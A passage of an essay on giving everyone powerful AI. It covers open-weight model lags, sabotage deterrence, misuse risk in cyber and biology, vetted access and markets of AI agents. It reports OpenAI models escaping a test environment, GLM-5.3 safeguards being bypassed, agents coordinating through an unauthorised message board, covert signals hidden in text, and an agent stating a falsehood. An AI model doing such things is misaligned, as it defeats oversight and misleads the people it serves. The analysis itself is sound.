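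Epoch AI first estimated the overall gap at about 7 points on its index, and later at 8 points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. So developers of open-weight models have roughly kept pace. This doesn't show that b is close to 1, because they may be keeping up by copying, and would fall behind if they had to do all the research themselves.

A short lag can hide a large difference in capability, because it measures the age of the closed model that an open model matches and leaves out the frontier's progress since then. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on an index of AI performance. Claude Fable 5 had meanwhile reached 60, nine points higher.

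Copying can limit how far followers lag behind the leader in time, but not how many times more capable the leader is. If followers could always copy a model four months after its release, no leader could stay more than four months ahead of them. But if progress accelerated until capability doubled every month, a four-month lead would make the leader 16 times as capable. To keep that ratio from growing, copying would have to speed up along with research, and a leader could easily slow it down by using its best model only internally, where rivals couldn't query or download it. Public measurements wouldn't show such a lead, because they only cover models that outsiders can test.

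Followers who rely on open-weight models also need companies to keep publishing them. Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese companies behind Kimi K2.6 and the GLM models, have been among the most important publishers. Rivalry between states can encourage publication, because a country that is behind gains influence if the world uses its models rather than the leader's. If that country took the lead, or came to see its models as military secrets, it might stop publishing them.

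A copied model doesn't come with chips, either, so the insurer could still run far more copies of it than the laundry owner.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

Besides trying to move faster, the leader could use its lead to stop the others, for example by cutting off their supply of chips, disabling their data centres or threatening them with weapons they couldn't counter. In the growth equation, this would reduce the followers' g to zero. A temporary lead could then become permanent even with b below 1, if at some point it was large enough and the leader was willing to use it. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

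*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that AI might provide. At the lower level, a state could overpower its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure might have this effect. The higher level, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", would remove that fear. It might come from AI that could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or from a missile defence that nothing could get through.

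No state has such weapons, and experts disagree about whether AI could provide them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to work even against a superintelligence. For instance, a country that feared for its submarines could build decoys. Other scholars argue that spies would soon steal whatever gave the leader its advantage. Rendall and colleagues also mention a reply that compares people trying to predict how a superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

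Hendrycks and colleagues propose preventing a monopoly through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, because success would leave them at that state's mercy and everyone would be in danger if the builders lost control of the AI. The saboteurs could secretly corrupt a training run, hack the data centre or bomb it. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

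We can write a state's decision as a simple inequality. Sabotage is worth the risk if

s × p × M > C

where s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, p is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to a monopoly, M is the loss if it did, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. Suppose that losing to a monopoly and fighting a nuclear war are equally bad, at 100 each, and that an attack has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, so C is 5. If s is 30% and p is 10%, the left side is only 3, and the state holds back. If p rises to 80% because the rival's AI is visibly improving itself, the left side is 24, and the state attacks. These numbers are invented.

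Rendall and colleagues question several of these terms. They consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project, which would make s small. Bombing data centres would be more reliable, but the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have nuclear weapons, so C would be enormous. Political leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and put p near zero. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres.

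A state might not be able to tell when a rival's AI project threatens it. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody would notice, but to stop an AI project, a state would have to strike first, over a training run that might look like any other. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A state might therefore bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, even good spies might report it too late.

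Sabotage would also usually only delay the leader. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to train the model, so the leader could start again elsewhere. An attack that set the leader back four months would cancel a four-month lead, but rivals would have to be able to attack again whenever the leader got ahead, and each attack would risk war.

Even if the threat worked perfectly, it would only preserve a balance between states. Hendrycks and colleagues combine it with strict measures to keep AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They want governments to track advanced chips and protect the parameters of the most advanced models from theft, and they warn that open-weight models make catastrophic misuse easier. Two superpowers could therefore deter each other for decades while both prevented anyone from publishing a frontier model. The laundry owner would live in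 a multipolar world, but she would have to rent the best AI from a company in one of the two countries, if it was willing to serve her.

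## Whether the world could withstand misuse by anyone

Besides rivalry, the risk of misuse would give a government reason to keep frontier models from the public. If the laundry owner has a right to a very capable AI, so does someone who wants to kill everyone in the city. The danger depends on what that person could do with the AI and how well everyone else could protect themselves.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

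*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He attributes it to luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

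His paper also covers dangers that come from states, or from billions of people each doing a little harm. The part that bears on AI for everyone has three premises:

1. At some point, a technology will let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Some people would use it, even at great cost to themselves.
3. Ordinary policing would not stop all of them.

If all three are true, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless states become far better at stopping crimes before they happen. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

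Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so it is hard to dispute that some people want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the threatened punishment. Police mostly catch people after a crime, which is too late if the crime kills millions.

The premise about technology is much less certain. A weapon can be fairly hard to make and still satisfy it, if it does enough damage. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions in a year, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He doesn't claim that such a technology exists or will exist, but he thinks it would be unreasonable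 to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

### How many disasters to expect

A simple formula shows what the premises imply:

expected disasters a year = users × share willing and able × chance of success

Suppose that five billion people use a powerful AI, that one in 100 million of them is willing and able to attempt a catastrophe in a given year, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Then fifty people try each year, and five succeed. To reduce that to one catastrophe a century, the chance of success would have to fall to 0.02%. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many people are willing and able to make an attempt.

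| Share willing and able | People who try each year | Disasters a year at a 10% chance | Chance of success that gives one a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 5 | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 500 | 0.0002% |

A chance of 0.02% is less demanding than it looks, because a plot usually has several stages. An attacker might need to learn what to do, get the materials, do the work correctly and avoid notice. If each stage had a 10% chance of success, the whole plot would have a 0.01% chance, and fifty attempts a year would produce a disaster about every 200 years. If AI made the learning certain to succeed, the interval would fall to about 20 years. If governments also cut the chance of getting the materials to 1%, it would return to about 200.

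The formula treats all disasters as alike, so it may overstate the value of reducing the number of attackers. In the formula, halving that number halves the expected number of disasters. Bostrom thinks it would reduce the risk of devastation by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, ten, or ten thousand. If the number needed spans five powers of ten, each equally likely, halving the attackers would prevent devastation in only about 6% of cases.

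The formula also leaves out harm that no person intends. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

### When attackers and defenders both have AI

Universal basic intelligence would help defenders as well as attackers, so an attack's chance of success could rise or fall. Which happens depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. In the laundry owner's dispute with her insurer, only the ratio of the two sides' AI mattered. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that in some conflicts the total matters too.

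One of their models concerns software with N undiscovered flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so on average

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

If the software has 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
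|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help the defender, because fewer flaws are left unfixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the enemy will go through the gap, so doubling the spending can much more than double the protection.

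The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws, but in practice they add them all the time. On the other hand, different AI tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They expect defenders to win in the long run if defenders' tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

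This reasoning only works where the defender can cover every weak point and doing so keeps the attacker out. They leave diseases and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) to future work.

### Cyber attacks

In 2026 both attackers and defenders got much better at finding software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's first model that could build a sophisticated cyber attack from start to finish by itself. Anthropic released it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test on part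 of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. However, a US government testing centre ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

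So restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about five months. They can now do a lot of work in that time. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 a flaw. A criminal gang could afford that too, but when a defender fixes a flaw in Linux, every Linux user can get the fix for free.

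People still have to install the fix. Once a flaw is public, attackers can study it. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The laundry owner's browser probably updates itself, but the maker of her ten-year-old card reader may have gone out of business, leaving no one to fix it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, an unpatched card reader is a gap in the wall, however many flaws OpenAI finds.

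The predicted wave of attacks has not yet appeared publicly. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is only weak evidence against the more alarming predictions, because criminals rarely announce which model they used and may need more than a month to carry out an attack. Models are also improving quickly at multi-stage attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

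### Biology

Tests of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology have produced very different results on a computer and in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. AI models working alone often did better than beginners using AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

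In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models available (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. They had no instructor, and the AI models had their safety filters switched off.

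Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

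Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. A modest gain on each task could matter a good deal if the gains multiply. A plot that needed five such tasks would then be about five times as likely to succeed.

The trial can't rule that out, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the lower actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested novices, using models that are now more than a year old. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same AI, since she would know when it was wrong. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to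 do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial is evidence against the idea that a chatbot alone can give anyone a virologist's skills. It is weaker evidence about today's models, and no evidence about how well the world would cope if an attacker succeeded. Nobody can distribute a fix for a new disease overnight, as developers can for a browser. To eliminate the vulnerability, a government would have to vaccinate or otherwise protect nearly everyone.

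### Persuasion

An attacker can also target people's beliefs. Most such attacks are ordinary crimes, which far more people are willing to commit than the attacks in the earlier table, though each attacker does far less damage. Suppose a fraudster has an AI phone a million people in the voices of their relatives, and one in 10,000 sends money, giving him 100 victims. If everyone had an AI that listened to the call and recognised 99% of such frauds, he would have one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how universal basic intelligence could work as a defence. It would protect best if nearly everyone had it, because otherwise fraudsters could concentrate on those who didn't.

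Political persuasion is harder to defend against, because people don't agree on what counts as an attack. The laundry owner would be glad if her AI blocked a call from someone impersonating her mother. But if it blocked a campaign message as manipulative, whoever trained it would be deciding what she heard about an election.

Hong and colleagues mention randomised trials of AI in political persuasion, but a trial that measures whether an AI changes someone's mind doesn't show what happens when opposing campaigns all use it. Their messages might cancel out, or might make people stop believing anything. One of Bostrom's scenarios is a mob that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join. He suggests that new technology could make such mobs easier to form. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion could have such an effect.

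### Spreading defence first

It would help to develop protective technologies before destructive ones, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. For example, he would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and hesitate to improve machines that make DNA. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized a similar idea as "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in essays from 2023 and 2025. He wanted people to build defensive technology quickly and to prefer kinds that don't need a central authority to decide who is dangerous.

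Defenses such as vaccines and secure browsers suit universal basic intelligence better than restricting AI does. They protect people whoever the attacker is and whichever model he has, so they still work if someone steals a secret model or publishes an open one. They also don't require people to trust a government or a company with the only strong AI.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defences would be enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. They compare four possible futures and, in their own judgment, the risk of misuse is high only in the one where governments regulate lightly and companies publish powerful models. They worry more about losing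 control of AI than about misuse, so even a perfect defence against terrorists wouldn't change their minds about a halt.

Their doubt is better founded for biology than for software, where defenders can search for flaws before attackers do and distribute a fix to millions of machines. Even for biology, a delay could help if governments used it to prepare. But Bostrom points out that developing defences first doesn't solve the problem if attackers still have the advantage once both offensive and defensive technologies are mature.

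### Strong models for vetted users only

AI companies now compromise by selling most of what their models can do to the public and keeping the most dangerous abilities for customers they have checked. In June 2026 the US government also became involved in choosing those customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government first ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both models offline. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, but it expected to widen access within weeks and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

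In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it had reached critical hacking abilities in tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra refuses some cyber requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders two levels of access (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers at the higher level, with extra identity checks and monitoring. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

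Vetting lowers the number of users in the formula. If 10,000 people have the strongest model, one in 100 million of them is dangerous and each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, we would expect one disaster every 100,000 years. The true rate would be higher, because dangerous people would try especially hard to get access. If one in 100,000 vetted users were dangerous, the rate would be one a century. Vetting mainly delays the risk, because an open-weight model with the same abilities would bring the number of users back to five billion.

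It can also get in the way of defenders. Axios reports that frontier models refused many defenders' requests. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on the lower level of Daybreak leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Unlike the laundry owner, a large bank can apply for approval and employ people to use the model. She still benefits when the bank's researchers report a flaw in software she also uses.

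With vetting, everyone could therefore still be guaranteed useful AI, but not equally capable AI. She could have an excellent model for leases, medicine and bookkeeping, and would probably never miss the ability to break into a browser. Deciding what to restrict is harder in biology, for the same reason that a cautious model might not answer her question about morphine. If companies restricted too much, people at small clinics would lose help that approved laboratories kept.

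Vetting also gives the people who do it power over who gets access. The June order excluded people by nationality, so a hospital's security team in a small country could have lost access to its model because of a decision in Washington. A fairer system might publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and let people appeal.

### Surveillance

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can look for signs of misuse in users' requests. GPT-6 Cyber now checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, which seems reasonable when the users are professional hackers. If every personal AI did the same, the assistant that knows about the laundry owner's debts and her mother's illness would also report on her to its supplier.

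A system that monitors AI use for attackers would also flag many innocent people. Suppose there are fifty attackers among five billion users, and the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every attacker. Investigators might manage to check everyone flagged, but if a government simply cut them all off, those innocent people would lose access to AI.

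People who ran open-weight models on their own computers would have privacy, since nobody else could see their questions. But if open models made mass destruction easy, governments that couldn't see those questions would have to watch what people did. Bostrom describes an extreme version of this, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. An AI analyses the recordings as they come in, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

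Bostrom offers the surveillance system as an illustration of what stopping every attacker might require, and doesn't conclude that anyone should build it. Such a system could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who believed that everything they said was on record might stop saying anything unusual. But a government couldn't build the system overnight after a dangerous discovery, so he considers building it beforehand and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that even this could make oppression more likely, since whoever took power later would only have to switch it on.

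Governments could also monitor particular materials instead of everybody. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to make it. The companies could then check each order, and people who never order DNA would keep their privacy. This wouldn't stop cyberattacks, because the only equipment they require is a computer.

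## How a world of personal AI agents would work

Most of the five billion people with a powerful AI would use it for ordinary things like finding somewhere to live. Suppose the laundry owner's mother can no longer manage stairs and needs a ground-floor flat near the hospital. She and the landlord could delegate a little of the work to AI, or nearly all of it.

### Renting a flat in three stages

In the first stage, AI only gives advice. The laundry owner finds the listings, and her AI tells her that one rent is high for the street and that another lease would make her mother pay for a broken boiler. She writes to the landlord and visits the flat, and her mother signs. Everyone involved could explain afterwards what they agreed to. People can already use AI this way.

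In the second stage, the laundry owner describes what her mother needs and can afford, and her agent contacts the agent of every landlord within two miles. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of AI agents, that an agent's time costs almost nothing, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early. It could begin bargaining in January 2026 over a flat for the summer of 2027. Ben Manning, one of the economists, gave MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, the example of an agent that finds and secures an apartment in place of a broker. The laundry owner still chooses between two or three offers, and she can still read the lease.

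A lot depends on whose agent she uses. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a website lends to its visitors. A rental website's agent may know more about the flats listed there, but it may also steer her towards the ones that earn the website most, and ignore flats listed elsewhere. The website might also refuse to deal with outside agents. The agent that universal basic intelligence gave her would then be of little use in her search, unless the law also required websites to admit it.

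In the third stage, the two agents negotiate without anyone reading along. They agree on a rent that changes every month. When a sensor reports a leak, they decide who was at fault and take $40 off the next payment. When her mother moves out, they compare records of the flat's condition and divide the deposit, and if they can't agree, another agent decides. They might also trade favours. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two people's assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way and is paid in a currency for agents, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. The mother's agent could give up a parking space in March and use the credit to get a moving van in June, and she might never hear about either trade.

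A society would have a post-human infosphere only if most leases, loans, repairs and insurance claims worked this way, and machines mostly based their decisions on records that other machines had made. For example, the ruling on the deposit would go into the mother's tenancy record. The next landlord's agent would read it and ask for a larger deposit, and a bank's agent might see that request and offer her a smaller loan. She could ask to see any of these records, but probably nobody would have followed the whole chain.

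### Why more agreements would become possible

The hoped-for gain from personal agents rests on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets are efficient. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. When this costs more than giving instructions inside an organisation, people form a firm. Shahidi and colleagues observe that much of this cost is human labour that agents could do very cheaply.

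Suppose the mother's new neighbour has a parking space that he doesn't use on Sundays. The laundry owner would pay up to $50 a month to park there when she visits, and he would accept anything over $30. At $40, each would be $10 better off, so the deal is worth $20 in total. But if it takes $30 worth of their time to find each other, haggle and write down the terms, they would end up $10 worse off between them, so the space stays empty. If their agents can do this for $1, the deal goes ahead and they gain $19 between them.

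For example, a neighbourhood might have 1,000 possible deals, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100.

| Cost of making a deal | Deals worth making | Total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 700 | $24,500 |
| $1 | 990 | $49,000 |

The total gain doubles, but most of the increase comes from making the original 700 deals more cheaply, and the 290 new ones add only about $4,200. Some of the saving is income that brokers and lawyers would lose. New deals would matter more if small opportunities like the parking space are much more common than large ones, which seems likely.

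Easier bargaining could also change which work firms do themselves. A hospital that runs its own laundry might instead buy clean sheets every morning from whichever local laundry offered the best price. But AI could also make large organisations cheaper to run, so it is hard to predict whether firms would get smaller. Some bargaining would still take more effort than it was worth. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's reasoning to the inside of an AI system, where the overhead would far exceed the useful work if every neuron had to compete with every other for resources.

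Agents could also make better market designs practical. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of deferred acceptance, a matching method from 1962. If landlords used it for flats with fixed rents, each tenant's agent would first apply for the tenant's favourite flat. Each landlord's agent would keep the best applicant so far and reject the others, who would apply for their next choice, until there were no applications left to make. No tenant and landlord would then both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method needs everyone to rank all their options. Few people would rank a thousand flats, but an agent that knew its user's tastes could.

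Agents could also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave because asking suggests she might be planning to have a child. If both sides commit their agents to asking every legally permitted question, asking reveals nothing. The mother could find out the same way whether a landlord would object to a wheelchair ramp.

However, the cost of a deal might not fall to $1. The neighbours' agents still have to divide the $20, and each side could buy more computing power to get a larger share. Under the contest formula used earlier for the hospital bill, with r = 1, two equal sides would each spend $5, which together is half the value of the deal. Both would still be better off than if the space stayed empty, but a stronger agent on one side could take most of what was left.

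Companies might also make their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet largely didn't eliminate price differences, although many economists had expected it to by making it easy to shop around. Some people also like doing business in person, and the mother might enjoy meeting her new landlord. In slides on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) list an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes as a counterpoint.

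### How well agents trade so far

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated town in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted specific items and amenities, such as particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant with live music or parking. The customers' agents had to search, ask questions and pay. A purchase that missed even one requirement was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay for it.

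When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents used an ordinary search engine instead, the leading commercial models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes without checking for parking or music. So the agents learned useful things by talking to one another.

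The agents did worse when they had more options. When the search engine returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They also tended to accept the first offer, so response speed gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. A landlord could exploit this by replying faster instead of making repairs. These models are now old, and newer ones may search more thoroughly.

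An agent can also negotiate well and still get the wrong thing because it doesn't know enough about the person it represents. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market in which agents traded employees' belongings, the interviews about what people wanted lasted less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, without asking him first. Choosing a home involves many more preferences than choosing a snowboard. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple, as in selling a house.

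Markets of AI agents don't always behave like markets of people. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both propose prices, and groups of human traders usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents reached that price less reliably than people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated, with AI agents, an experiment about sellers who know more than their customers, as mechanics do. When people played, 50% to 60% of sellers took part. Participation among the agents was often close to 100%, but trade was much more concentrated. Some seller agents traded at a loss when they could have stayed out and lost nothing.

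### What could go wrong when many agents interact

AI agents can clog a market by making it easy to apply. Suppose 50 households are looking for 50 flats. If each household applies for five, the landlords receive 250 applications. If every household's agent applies for every flat, they receive 2,500 for the same 50 flats. Landlords also could no longer tell from an application that somebody wanted that particular flat. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who already receive large numbers of applications written with AI.

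One remedy is to charge for each attempt. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents that crawl their pages. But a $5 fee per application would bring back some of the burden that agents had removed, and a rich family could still apply everywhere. A limit of five applications per family would be fairer, and under deferred acceptance each family would only have to submit one ranking. Both the limit and the single ranking would require a way to check that ten applicants aren't one person with ten agents. Shahidi and colleagues mention a system that identifies people by scanning their irises, though it would work properly only if nearly everyone joined.

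Mistakes could also spread from one agent to the next. If each mistake leads on average to R further mistakes, and R is below 1, a single one eventually produces

total mistakes = 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or above, it grows until something outside the formula stops it. If the mother's tenancy record wrongly showed that she owed rent, the error might reach her bank, her insurer and the next landlord the same morning.

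Tomašev and colleagues compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They expect personal agents to bargain ever faster, since each user wants the best deal, and they fear that a crash among agents could spread to the ordinary economy. They suggest keeping the agents' markets partly separate, for example with a special currency and controls on exchanging it for money. The separation could never be complete, because a market with no effect on anyone's flat or bank balance would be useless. It would also require cooperation, since no single company or country decides how closely the two economies are connected. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that where such an economy ends up is a design choice. Tomašev and colleagues agree that people could design it, but think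 we are heading for one that emerges by accident.

#### Many agents, one model

If a thousand tenants each use an agent with a 1% chance of misreading a new housing law, and the agents err independently, about ten tenants will get bad advice. If all the agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The average is still ten, but a housing court could handle ten faulty leases much more easily than a thousand.

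A shared model also weakens the check each side provides on the other. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of overlooking an error in a lease. If the landlord's agent and the tenant's agent are independent, both will miss it only once in 10,000 leases. If they share the same blind spot, both will miss it once in 100. A government that guarantees everyone an AI therefore has a reason to let people choose among suppliers, as Frazier's token vouchers would. The choice would help only if the suppliers offered different models, rather than the same model under several brands.

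#### Collusion

Different models may also bargain differently. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had five buyer agents and five seller agents trade lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. Any price in between would benefit both, but sellers could push the price towards $100 by cooperating. In the basic version, the sellers could message one another every round. Sellers running Claude 3.7 Sonnet were significantly more willing to compromise with buyers than sellers running GPT-4.1, which suggests that buyers could gain from a mixture of models.

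If a regulator banned messages between landlords' agents, the agents might still find ways to coordinate. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They might hide signals in ordinary text, such as the order in which a listing mentions the garden and the garage. Someone who read every message might still be unable to tell these signals from harmless conversation. The paper deliberately describes threats that few people have yet seen in practice. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a test had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. Regulators could also look for collusion in results rather than messages, and would have a reason to investigate if rents stayed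 high while many flats stood empty.

#### Records nobody can follow

Agents could become incomprehensible even in ordinary language, by writing more than people have time to read. If the mother's agent exchanges 20 messages of 100 words with each of 100 landlords, the messages total 200,000 words, which would take her about 14 hours to read. Websites might also offer pages for agents only, with data in whatever form machines process fastest, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that people would find such dealings harder to inspect. The mother could ask her agent for a summary, but it would be summarising its own conduct. Another AI could check the summary, preferably one that runs on a different model.

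The records might also be wrong. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog falsely said that it had just moved into a new place and had a chair there. The remark did no harm, but if an agent invented a similar detail about a tenant, a later agent might treat it as fact.

If nobody can reconstruct what happened, it is hard to decide who should pay for a mistake. The law could hold the mother responsible because she delegated the decision, or the company that supplied her agent. Shahidi and colleagues regard this as unsettled, although a 2024 European Union directive extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. Better records could help. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google payment system in which a cryptographically signed "mandate" authorises an agent's payment. A mandate could prove that the mother had agreed to pay up to $900 a month,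 but it couldn't show whether a better agent would have got the flat for $800.

### An economy of copied minds

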